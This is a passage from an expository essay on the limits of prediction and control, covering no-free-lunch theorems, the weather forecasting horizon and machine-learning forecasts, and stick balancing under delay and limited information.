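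Ebtekar and colleagues respond by abandoning absolute simplicity. Their ideal learner favours programs that are short given everything the agent already has, including its code, its stored files and any sources it can consult. They prove that a rival can predict better than this learner only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data. This seems to be the strongest defence of a general-purpose learner, although this learner is incomputable as well. But the proof only limits the learner's regret, which is how much worse it predicts than a rival. In a world where only a predictor with the answers built in would do well, the learner can still get most of its predictions wrong.

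### Structure in real data

Whether real problems are simple is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested it in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by compressing real datasets, since a file that compresses well must have a short description. A large collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled its contents at random. If the text had been uniformly random, the chance of compressing it to 393 megabytes would have been below $10^{-1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$.

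Text can be orderly while its labels are unpredictable, so Goldblum and colleagues also compressed labels, using trained neural networks. This worked on most of the datasets they tried. They then took a small network designed for images and trained it on tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. The network still predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels were now unrelated. A bound based mainly on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

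Language models also favour simple patterns. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Goldblum and colleagues found some of this preference even in untrained models with random settings, but the effect was slight for sequences of 100 binary digits. On their measure of complexity, uniformly random sequences averaged 98.4 and those from untrained GPT-2 models about 98.0. After training, the models' averages fell to between 46 and 61. Most of the preference in this test came from training on human text, so the result is stronger evidence that our world has structure than that networks start with the right bias.

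They also questioned the common view that each problem needs its own specialised learner. They combined a small image classifier, GoogLeNet, with a larger one, ViT, and added a penalty that favoured the small one whenever it fitted the training data. The figures are the percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
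| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combined model matched the better of the two on the smallest and largest problems and lost about three points on CIFAR-100. Choosing among many models also takes fewer held-back examples than one might expect. By one calculation, if the best of 100 million models were picked using 20,000 held-back examples, its error on new cases would, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. This holds only if the new cases come from the same source as the held-back ones.

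These results make it very hard to believe that real problems are a uniform sample of all possible problems. They are weaker evidence of how often learning fails, because people tend to collect and publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that no mathematical proof can establish what all real datasets are like.

### Justification relative to a model

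Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend learning algorithms without claiming that the world is simple. In the no-free-lunch theorems, an algorithm takes in data and returns predictions. Many standard algorithms also need a *model*, a set of candidate rules that the user supplies, so it makes sense to ask whether they make good use of whatever model they receive.

Suppose the robot's designer supplies the model "at most one of the three features matters". This model contains eight rules: always jam, never jam, and two rules each for rain, the market and school (jam only when the feature is present, or only when it is absent). Only one of the eight, a market rule, fits all five observations. If the model is right, the robot will predict all three unseen rows correctly.

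*Empirical risk minimisation* is the general method of choosing the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. For a model with $|F|$ rules and $n$ independent examples from a fixed source, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, does almost as badly as the worst rule in the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that picking the rule with the fewest training errors is clearly better justified.

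This guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. If the labels were random, the guarantee would still hold, but it wouldn't help with prediction, because every rule in a small model, even the best, would be wrong about half the time on new cases.

It also allows the robot to fail. In the completion where all three of its predictions are wrong, the market rule is wrong on three of the eight kinds of morning. No other rule in the designer's model does better, so the algorithm has found the best rule available and still gets every new case wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, which leads back to Hume's problem. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about methods that weigh a rule's fit to the data against its complexity.

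### Failure without averages

None of these replies gives us a learner that succeeds in every world. Without assuming a uniform average, Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows how far any learner must fall short of that. Belot considers an agent that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts each digit before it appears. The agent succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

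Once an agent has stopped making mistakes, the rest of the sequence is what the agent would produce by treating its own predictions as the data. Each finite opening therefore has only one continuation that the agent predicts perfectly. The finite openings can be put in a numbered list, so the sequences on which the agent succeeds can be too, but the set of all infinite sequences is too large to list. Each agent therefore succeeds on a countable infinity of sequences and fails on all the others, which are uncountable.

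Belot also shows that every agent has an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction and succeeds only where the original fails. Some agents are still better than others, whereas in Wolpert's average they were all equal. For any agent, Belot constructs another that succeeds on all the same sequences and some more, so no agent is the best.

A weaker standard allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. Each agent then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these still form what topologists call a *meagre* set. This means that if two players take turns adding digits to a sequence, a player who wants the agent to fail can always win. On each turn, that player adds digits the agent predicts wrongly until its error rate is at least half. Belot proves a similar result for agents and sequences that computer programs can generate.

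A meagre set can nonetheless have probability one. Suppose the bridge jams on day $n$ with probability $1/n$, independently of other days, and the robot always predicts "no jam". With probability one, the share of its predictions that are wrong shrinks to zero, even though the sequences on which this happens form a meagre set. Belot notes that learning also becomes easy under stronger assumptions, such as when the agent knows that the digits come from repeated tosses of one biased coin. The theorem shows that every learner fails on a vast number of possible sequences, but not how likely an agent in our world is to meet one of them.

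## Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasters, unlike the learners in the last section, don't have to guess the rule from a few cases, because physicists have long known the main laws of fluid motion. Their forecasts still fail because forecasters have to start from the current state of the whole atmosphere, which nobody can measure exactly. How far ahead they can forecast depends on how fast the initial errors grow.

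### How small errors grow

In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow in proportion to their own size, so they double at regular intervals. If an error starts at size $e_0$, doubles every $T$ days and makes the forecast useless at size $E$, the forecast lasts

$$t = T\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a doubling time of about three days for errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems. Suppose a forecaster can locate a storm to within 50 km, and the forecast becomes useless once it is 800 km out. That takes four doublings, or 12 days. Locating the storm to within 25 km buys three more days, and so does every further halving. A 30-day forecast would need an initial error of about 780 metres, and a 60-day forecast about 76 centimetres. The cost rises steeply, but good enough measurements could reach any lead time.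 The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a famous model of chaos in 1963, with only three equations, that behaves in this way.

In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is less predictable than that. It contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change fastest. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) cites an error-doubling time of about five days in models of the large-scale circulation, but only a few minutes for structures such as thunderstorms. Errors also spread from small motions to large ones. If a forecaster measures a storm perfectly but misses the clouds inside it, the forecast will soon have the clouds wrong, and those errors will gradually spread to the forecast of the storm itself.

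Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model represent smaller motions. But if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement buys only 3.5 more days. The next halving buys 1.75 days, and so on:

$$7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + \dots = 14 \text{ days}.$$

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the range of the original forecast. In Lorenz's own calculation, motions the size of a cumulus cloud were predictable for about an hour, ordinary weather systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks.

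The total time is finite only if the small motions have enough energy. Suppose the energy at wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves per unit of distance) falls off as $k^{-p}$. An error then takes a time roughly proportional to $k^{(p-3)/2}$ to spread to the next larger scale. In ordinary turbulence $p = 5/3$, so each halving of scale adds about 63% as much time as the last, and the total is finite. If $p$ were 3, each halving would add the same amount of time, and the forecast range would have no limit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, cite growing evidence that errors in the atmosphere's medium-sized motions grow much as they do when $p = 5/3$.

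This is still a physical argument, not a theorem about the real atmosphere. Palmer noted that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. Palmer linked the question to the then unsolved problem of whether smooth flows can break down. An AI system has since proved that they can, as OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof constructs a shrinking vortex under a smooth outside force. A breakdown in one specially constructed flow doesn't show how errors spread in ordinary weather.

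### Practical and intrinsic limits

Zhang and colleagues distinguish the *practical* limit, which is how far ahead forecasters can predict with realistic errors in their measurements and models, from the *intrinsic* limit, which is how far ahead they could predict if both were nearly perfect. The practical limit has increased, with useful forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern reaching about seven days ahead in the late 1980s and about ten days by 2018. By convention, a forecast is useful if its departures from the seasonal average have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual departures.

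To estimate the intrinsic limit, Zhang and colleagues compared runs of the main European forecasting model with one another. From each of six start dates, they ran ten 20-day forecasts with slightly different initial conditions. When the initial differences were about as large as today's measurement errors, the runs took 10 to 12 days to become as different from one another as weather picked at random from the same season. With initial differences a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. If the differences had doubled steadily every three days, the tenfold reduction would have added ten days, but it added only three to five.

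The differences first appeared where rain was falling and spread throughout the midlatitudes within three days. Features under 200 km across became unpredictable in less than three days, and those under 1,000 km in less than ten.

A simple equation fitted these results well:

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\alpha\varepsilon + \beta)(1-\varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the squared error as a share of its maximum. The $\alpha$ term is ordinary chaotic growth, in proportion to the existing error. The $\beta$ term represents errors arriving from small-scale motions such as convection, and it keeps adding error even when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Setting $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.0007$ per day roughly reproduces the experiment. The equation then gives these times for the squared error to reach 90% of its maximum:

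| Initial error compared with today's | Days without the $\beta$ term | Days with the $\beta$ term |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| One tenth | 19.0 | 14.8 |
| One hundredth | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| Zero | no limit | 14.9 |

The first tenfold improvement is worth having, but the second buys only about three hours.

This estimate depends on the model simulating error growth correctly, because Zhang and colleagues compared the model's runs with each other. They repeated one pair of runs on an American model with a finer grid and found similar error growth. They thought better models would probably show faster growth at small scales, which would make two weeks optimistic. Žagar and Szunyogh disputed the method, and Zhang's co-authors answered them in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

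Others doubt that the small scales matter so much in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in simulations of two winter storms were largest at the longest wavelengths from the start, which suggests that poor measurement of the large-scale pattern may often be what limits a forecast. Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* reports that Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth put the ultimate limit much higher, at around 129 days.

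### Thirty-day forecasts made in hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) challenges the two-week limit with GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the state six hours after the second. It can then use its own predictions as inputs to forecast as far ahead as needed. It learned from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

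Vonich and Hakim looked for the initial conditions that would have produced the best forecast:

- They ran GraphCast from the ERA5 conditions for a given date and measured how far the forecast differed from what ERA5 recorded afterwards.
- They calculated how a small change to each input would change this error. This is possible because every operation in a neural network has a derivative.
- They adjusted all the inputs slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated this up to 100 times.
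- They began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it by three days at a time, because fitting a long forecast all at once is much harder.

They did this for 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 of these cases, they tuned the initial conditions against 32 days of weather. A 15-day forecast from these conditions was about as accurate as an ordinary five-day one. Forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful, by the 0.6 standard, for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill at 33 days.

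No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, because the method requires data on the weather being predicted. A forecaster could in principle apply the average correction across all start times in advance, but adding it to the ordinary initial conditions reduced the error by only 1–2%. Nearly all the benefit came from corrections specific to each day, and much of their pattern changed within a day or two.

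The corrections were about as large as typical measurement errors, but they had to be extremely precise. With arithmetic of about seven significant digits, tuning wasn't worthwhile much beyond 14 days, so Vonich and Hakim used about 16 digits for the longer forecasts. Weather stations and satellites don't measure the atmosphere to even seven digits.

The tuning also compensated for some of GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned initial conditions to another neural network, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. They accept that the tuning both improved the estimates of the atmosphere and corrected for GraphCast's errors, though Pangu-Weather could use only half of the tuned input, which may also explain part of the difference.

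### Whether AI models have a butterfly effect

In popular use, the "butterfly effect" is the idea that a butterfly's wings could set off a distant tornado. Meteorologists often reserve the term for Lorenz's 1969 argument that errors from tiny motions spread to larger scales and limit every forecast. Palmer describes an experiment by Tobias Selz and George Craig, who divided the usual initial errors by 1,000. The remaining errors grew very quickly at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument predicts, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

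In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found the same gap in every AI forecasting model they trained on weather data. The models are still chaotic, but small errors grow at the same rate however small they are. In terms of the equation above, these models have an $\alpha$ term but hardly any $\beta$ term.

They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. One network gave useful "backcasts" for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Running the real atmosphere backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase details, and reversing them makes the slightest error grow explosively. The network had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the atmosphere.

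Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a toy system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. A network trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. When the training data included everything, the network had rapid error growth like the real system's, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

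The official versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version does so for only 2.0 days, and small errors grow much faster in it. Some of this drop may occur simply because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, which gives its own errors more chances to accumulate.

These findings weaken the case for a 30-day limit. Large-scale errors grew about eight times as fast in the toy system as in the network trained without the small scales. If GraphCast also underestimates error growth, it could make the atmosphere look far more predictable than it is. Tuning the initial conditions in hindsight might also have given them errors that happened to cancel the later effects of thunderstorms that GraphCast can't represent.

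Vonich and Hakim reasonably reply that they compared their forecasts with the record of the real atmosphere, so a model that was merely too smooth should have drifted away from it. If thunderstorms disrupted the large-scale pattern within two weeks, it is hard to see how a model without thunderstorms could follow that pattern for a month from any initial conditions. They think it more likely that small-scale errors affect the large scales only weakly, in which case the missing butterfly effect would be a minor defect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues partly agree. They argue that leaving out the small scales makes forecasts more accurate, because the network learns their average effect without taking on their errors. They also warn against assuming that physics-based models are right about how errors grow.

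The 30-day result therefore casts doubt on whether two weeks is a natural limit on forecasting, at least for the largest weather patterns. A convincing test would be to find such initial conditions without knowing the outcome. Until someone does, forecasters cannot reduce the uncertainty beyond about two weeks with the data and computation they have on the day.

### A calibrated forecaster and a farmer

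A forecaster who can't tell whether it will freeze next week can still estimate the chance. Weather services typically run about 50 simulations from slightly different initial conditions. If 15 of the 50 have frost, the estimated chance is 30%. The forecaster is calibrated if frost occurs in 30% of the cases where the estimated chance was 30%.

Suppose a farmer can protect a crop for 10 a night, and a frost costs 100 if the crop is unprotected. If the chance of frost is $p$, leaving the crop unprotected costs $100p$ on average, so the farmer should protect it whenever $p$ is above 10%. Decisions made this way are correct but still fail at a known rate. When the forecast is 30%, the farmer protects the crop, and the protection is wasted on 70% of nights. When the forecast is 5%, the farmer leaves the crop unprotected and loses it on one night in twenty.

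Over 100 nights, 20 with a 30% forecast and 80 with a 5% forecast, there are 10 frosts on average. Treating each night's potential loss separately, the average costs are:

| Policy | Nights protected | Unprotected frosts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Always protect | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Protect above 10% | 20 | 4 | 600 |
| Know the weather in advance | 10 | 0 | 100 |

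The forecasts save the farmer 400. Perfect foresight would save another 500, which the farmer loses because some uncertainty remains. The farmer could avoid every crop loss by protecting every night, but would then waste protection on 90 nights instead of 14. Even a farmer who always makes the best choice given the forecasts will often be disappointed. The reward loss of a calibrated agent comes up again in Hyvärinen's theory.

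To be valuable, a frost forecast must separate the risky nights from the safe ones as well as being calibrated. A forecaster who said "10%" every night would be calibrated, since frost comes on 10 nights in 100, but the farmer would save nothing. Separating the nights gets harder with lead time, and once the initial conditions no longer help, the best forecast left is the usual frequency for the season.

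Relief agencies make the same calculation as the farmer. Palmer says they set a threshold probability in advance and send food, medicine and shelter once the forecast chance of a disaster exceeds it. Some shipments will be unnecessary, but if the agencies waited for certainty, the aid would arrive after the disaster.

AI models now produce well-calibrated sets of forecasts with less computation than physics-based models, according to Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*. But training often calibrates each variable or place separately, which doesn't guarantee correct probabilities for combinations of events. For example, a model might correctly forecast a 10% chance of frost at each of two farms. Both farms freeze on 1% of nights if their frosts are independent, but on 10% if they always freeze together. An insurer covering both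 needs to know how often they freeze on the same night. Beucler and colleagues also note that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, because the training data contain nothing like them. Good calibration in ordinary weather is therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated for the extremes that could cause the most damage.

### What a competent agent must be able to predict

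The farmer needs only one probability for each decision, but longer tasks require more knowledge. The theorem by Richens and colleagues, used earlier to bound the error in the delivery robot's picture of its town, implies that an agent competent at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned a predictive model of its world, even if nobody designed it to have one.

The proof recovers that model by offering the agent choices. Suppose the robot will cross the bridge 100 times and must commit at the start to either "at most $k$ crossings on time" or "more than $k$ on time". A competent robot picks the more likely goal. If the bridge is reliable 90% of the time, the robot will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switch to "at most $k$" at around $k = 90$. An observer can infer the 90% figure from where the robot switches, whether or not the robot stores that number anywhere.

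Longer tasks require more accurate knowledge, even from a fairly unsuccessful agent. If the robot's chance of success on goals of up to 10,001 steps is at least a tenth of the best achievable, its choices must reveal the 90% figure to within about 1.3 percentage points. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.1%, an agent whose chance of success on goals of 101 steps is at least 90% of the best achievable may be wrong by up to 0.47 points, so it could treat the event as impossible and still meet that standard.

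The theorem requires an agent to know probabilities, which is possible even when individual outcomes are unpredictable. Suppose an organiser must fix the dates of ten outdoor concerts months ahead, in a place where it rains on 30% of days. If the days are independent and no forecast reaches that far, the chance that all ten stay dry is $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8%. An organiser who knows the odds and plans perfectly will still get rain on at least one date more than 97% of the time. This organiser is still optimal by Richens and colleagues' standard, as was the delivery robot that nearly always missed its target of 95 parcels.

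An agent that can't learn even the odds accurately enough must fall short of that standard on at least one long goal, as the delivery robot would if its model of the town were too rough. This is only an analogy for the weather, because the theorem assumes a fully visible, unchanging world, while forecasters can't observe every cloud and the climate is changing.

The requirement also disappears for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach with its next action, even if no useful bound on the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. The agent can pick the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work. Agents with longer goals can sometimes get by with predicting less if they correct their course as they go, as a person does when balancing a stick.

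## Balancing a stick

Small errors grow both in weather forecasting and in balancing a stick on a fingertip, but the person balancing the stick can act to counter them. The physics of a falling stick is completely known, yet someone who understands it may still drop the stick because they see each movement late and slightly wrong. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by feedback, quantifies how much this delay and inaccuracy impair balancing.

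### Why short sticks fall too fast

Suppose a stick leans slightly while the hand under it stays still. The further it leans, the faster it falls:

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{l}\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the tilt, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $l$ is the stick's effective length. For a uniform stick, the effective length is two thirds of the full length. The tilt soon grows in proportion to $e^{pt}$, with $p=\sqrt{g/l}$. At an effective length of 1 m it doubles about every 0.22 seconds, and at 0.1 m about every 0.07 seconds.

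*Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (Milton, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) measured how fast expert stick balancers react. The experts wore glasses that turned opaque for half a second, and they made their first corrective movement about 0.23 seconds after their sight returned. In that time, the tilt of the 0.1 m stick doubles more than three times.

### The least possible amplification

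Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model the hand as a moving cart with the stick hinged on top. They ask how much the feedback amplifies the person's errors in seeing where the stick is. If an error oscillates at some frequency, the amplification $|T|$ is the size of the sway it causes divided by the size of the error. When the person looks at a point at or above the effective length, the amplification at the worst frequency satisfies

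$$\max |T| \ge e^{p\tau}, \qquad p=\sqrt{\frac{(M+m)\,g}{M\,l}},$$

where $\tau$ is the delay, and $M$ and $m$ are the effective masses of the arm and the stick. For a light stick, $p$ is close to $\sqrt{g/l}$. Even a 20 kg gym bar raises it by only about 10% if the person can move their whole body, though holding the bar up is tiring.

The proof also considers how the system responds to signals that grow over time:

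- Without correction, the stick's tilt grows as $e^{pt}$. Feedback can stop this only if $T$ equals exactly 1 for a signal growing at that rate.
- The person responds to the stick as it was $\tau$ seconds ago, when a signal growing at rate $p$ was smaller by a factor of $e^{p\tau}$. The rest of the feedback loop has to make up that factor.
- A delay shifts a steady oscillation in time without making it smaller, so for oscillations nothing cancels the extra factor. By a theorem of complex analysis, a stable system's response to growing signals can't exceed its largest response to steady oscillations. At some frequency, the amplification must therefore be at least $e^{p\tau}$.

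For a light stick, this gives:

| Effective length | Full length | Least amplification, 0.2 s delay | Least amplification, 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.5 m | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 m | 0.375 m | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 m | 0.15 m | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Leong and Doyle treat a delay of 0.3 seconds as typical and say 0.2 seconds is probably too fast to be realistic. Even with a 0.2-second delay, a person who misjudges the position of the shortest stick by 5 mm at the worst frequency will make it sway by at least 36 mm.

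The bound applies to every linear controller, including one that uses the physics to predict where the stick is now from where it was a moment ago. Prediction doesn't avoid the bound because any error in seeing the stick's earlier position carries over into the predicted one.

The bound does not prove that the stick will fall. With perfect eyesight there would be no error to amplify, and a large sway does no harm if the arm can follow it. Participants in Milton and colleagues' experiment sat with their backs against a chair, which limited their reach to about a third of a metre. If random disturbances have no maximum size, a person with limited reach will eventually drop any stick with probability one, but a long stick could stay up for a very long time.

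A controller can reduce the amplification at some frequencies only by accepting more at others. Leong and Doyle call this the waterbed effect and use it to explain why people sway more as the task gets harder. Milton and colleagues instead attribute the sway to corrections that switch on and off. The best balancers in their study seemed not to notice tilts below about 0.8 degrees, so their corrections switched as the stick crossed that threshold, and such switching also causes oscillations.

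### Where the person looks

If the person looks below the effective length, and can't see the rest of the stick, Leong and Doyle's bound becomes

$$\max |T| \ge e^{p\tau}\,\left|\frac{p+q}{p-q}\right|, \qquad q=\sqrt{\frac{g}{l-l_0}},$$

where $l_0$ is the height of the point they look at. The extra factor appears because the hand can move one way while the stick tilts the other, so that a low point on the stick hardly seems to move. At the very bottom, the person sees only the movement of their own hand and learns nothing about the tilt.

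For a light stick with an effective length of 1 m, watching a point 0.5 m up instead of the top makes the smallest possible amplification 5.8 times larger. With a 0.2-second delay, it rises from 1.9 to about 11, which is worse than for a 0.1 m stick when the person watches its top. Leong and Doyle suggest trying this with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks the view of the tip. They report no measurements of their own but say that other researchers' experiments agree.

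### How short a stick people can balance

Milton and colleagues started with 66 students and trained those who showed promise. Six became the study's experts after 10 to 85 days of practice. All six could balance sticks at least 0.39 m long for four minutes, and two could do so with a 0.32 m stick. Nobody could do it with a stick shorter than 0.2 m. With a delay of 0.23 seconds, Leong and Doyle's bound gives an amplification of at least 4.8 at 0.32 m and 7.2 at 0.2 m.

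Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, tested the effect of delay directly. They asked 27 people to balance a simulated stick on a screen by moving a computer mouse, and added delays of up to 0.3 seconds to those already present. In theory, the shortest stick that a person can balance by responding only to its delayed tilt and speed has a full length of

$$L = \tfrac34\, g\,\tau^2.$$

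Doubling the delay should therefore make the shortest stick a person can balance four times as long. The results fit this pattern well for 21 of the 27 people, though everyone needed a longer stick than the formula gives. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in perceiving the stick and in making corrections.

The experiment supports the link between delay and length but doesn't show which theory of control is right. Leong and Doyle's bound has the same pattern, since the length for a given amplification is proportional to $\tau^2$. At the shortest length in the formula, the least amplification their bound allows is about 4.1, whatever the delay.

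For a delay of 0.23 seconds, the formula gives a minimum stick length of 0.39 m. The two experts who balanced a 0.32 m stick therefore seem to have done more than respond to old information. Milton and colleagues think the experts predicted the stick's movement using an internal model of how it falls. People may not always predict in this way, since *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* concludes that they use plain delayed feedback when the stick moves along a track.

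### One bit for every doubling

Feedback can also fail because it carries too little information, even if it arrives at once. The *data-rate theorem* says how much is enough. Suppose an error is multiplied by $a$ at every step, and the controller learns about it only by receiving one of $M$ possible messages per step. Such a message carries at most $\log_2 M$ bits, and to keep the error bounded this must be at least

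$$\log_2 a .$$

If the error doubles at every step, the controller needs at least one bit per step, or one answer to a yes-or-no question.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, give a simple proof by counting. Suppose the error triples at every step, starts at a random point in a range 1 cm wide, and must end within a target range that is also 1 cm wide. Ten steps stretch the starting range to 59,049 cm. Ten yes-or-no messages can select only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different series of corrections, and each series brings at most 1 cm of the stretched range into the target. The chance of success is therefore at most 1,024 in 59,049, or 1.7%. After 20 steps it is at most 0.03%. This limit holds even if someone tells the controller about every random disturbance in advance.

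They also show that one bit is enough if the error grows by less than a factor of two per step. The sensor reports whether the error is positive or negative, and the controller pushes the other way by an amount that halves the range of possible errors. Occasionally, the sensor uses its bit to report whether the error has left the expected range. If it has, the controller widens the range until it contains the error again. Growth by a factor of exactly two requires three possible messages when there are random disturbances. The scheme also assumes that the controller can push as hard as necessary.

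A constant delay of $d$ steps does not increase the number of messages needed, but it lets the error grow by a further factor of $a^d$ before the correction arrives. This factor is the discrete-time equivalent of $e^{p\tau}$ for the stick. An agent whose observations arrive late can therefore have enough information to keep the error bounded but still be unable to keep it small.

For a light stick, the required rate is $p/\ln 2$ bits per second, or about 4.5 at an effective length of 1 m and 14 at 0.1 m. Human eyesight seems able to supply these rates easily, which fits Leong and Doyle's view that vision limits the task because of its delay.

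More computing power can't make up for a sensor that provides too little information. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that measurements must supply information about the unstable part of the system at least as fast as errors in that part grow, whatever the controller does with them. This rate is not always enough, because some measurements leave a pattern of uncertainty that requires extra information.

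### When the agent does not know the system

So far the agent has known exactly how fast errors grow. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2014) considers a controller that knows this only approximately. If the controller knows that the growth factor is exactly 2.35, it needs more than 1.23 bits per step. If it knows only that the factor is between 1.65 and 2.35, the requirement rises to 1.28 bits. The controller therefore needs more data when it is uncertain about the factor than when it knows the factor has the largest value in the range.

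If the growth factor is uncertain enough, no amount of information about the error is enough for the controllers they study to keep the stick balanced. Suppose the factor could be anything from 2 to 4. Even if the controller knows that the error is exactly 1 cm, the next error could be anywhere from 2 to 4 cm. That range is as wide as the initial range of −1 to 1 cm, so the controller is as uncertain about the error as when it started. An agent that learns could use experience to narrow down the growth factor, but these controllers never do.

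Learning the system can itself take an enormous amount of data. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, prove this for systems with fewer inputs than states, where a state is one of the numbers that describe the system at a given moment. Their proof uses a chain of $n$ states:

- The agent can push only on the last state. Each push moves one state up the chain per step, and every link shrinks it by a factor $\mu$, which is less than 1.
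- The first state does not correct itself. Random disturbances keep moving it, and it drifts further and further away unless the agent brings it back.
- The link into the first state may reverse the direction of the push. The agent knows everything else about the chain, but it doesn't know whether this link does so.

If the agent guesses the direction wrong, its corrections drive the first state away. To learn the direction, it must push and see which way the first state moves. By then the effect of the push has been multiplied by $\mu^n$, while the disturbances have not shrunk. Averaging over $N$ trials reduces the effect of the disturbances by a factor of only $\sqrt{N}$, so the number of trials needed grows roughly as $\mu^{-2n}$.

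Suppose each link halves the push, the pushes are typically as strong as the disturbances, and the agent accepts a 5% risk that its controller won't work. Tsiamis and colleagues' theorem implies that the agent then needs at least 243 steps of data for a chain of 5 states, about 249,000 for 10 and 260 billion for 20. At one step per second, 260 billion steps would take more than 8,000 years.

An agent that already knew the direction could stabilise the chain without any of this data. Without that knowledge, an agent has to experiment, as with the two treatments, but its only means of experimenting here is very weak.

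The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't establish how common such hard systems are. The proof also relies on the disturbances affecting only the first state. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether stabilisation can be this hard to learn when disturbances affect every state, since those disturbances would replace some of the experiments the learner would otherwise have to run.

In other chains, the agent's pushes have too much effect. If each state keeps a running total of the one before it, a small test push can build up into a very large error. Tsiamis and colleagues show that when an agent must control such a system while learning about it, its regret can also grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

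### Faster reactions and more actuators

Better hardware can make a given task much easier. For the stick with an effective length of 0.1 m, a robot with a delay of 0.01 seconds has a minimum amplification of 1.1, compared with 7.2 at 0.2 seconds. At the shorter delay, the delay bound hardly matters for sticks that people might want to balance.

The trade-off between delay and length remains, and Leong and Doyle expect robots and other organisms to face it too. The robot's minimum amplification reaches 7.2 again at an effective length of a quarter of a millimetre. For any delay above zero, some unstable systems are too fast to control accurately with imperfect sensors, but an agent is guaranteed to fail only if it has to control one of them. If its reactions get faster while its tasks stay the same, it can end up operating far from the limit.

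More actuators, the parts through which an agent acts on a system, help in a similar way. In the chain of 20 states, with a second actuator halfway along, no push has to pass through more than 10 links, and the theorem's minimum falls from 260 billion steps to about 249,000. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021) show in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* that if inputs or random disturbances act directly on every state, the data needed to identify the system grow only polynomially with the number of states. They also point out that actuating every state may be physically impossible. In that case, the difficulty depends on how many links lie between the agent's actuators and the states it needs to control, and on how much of each push gets through.

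## Playing a game too large to compute

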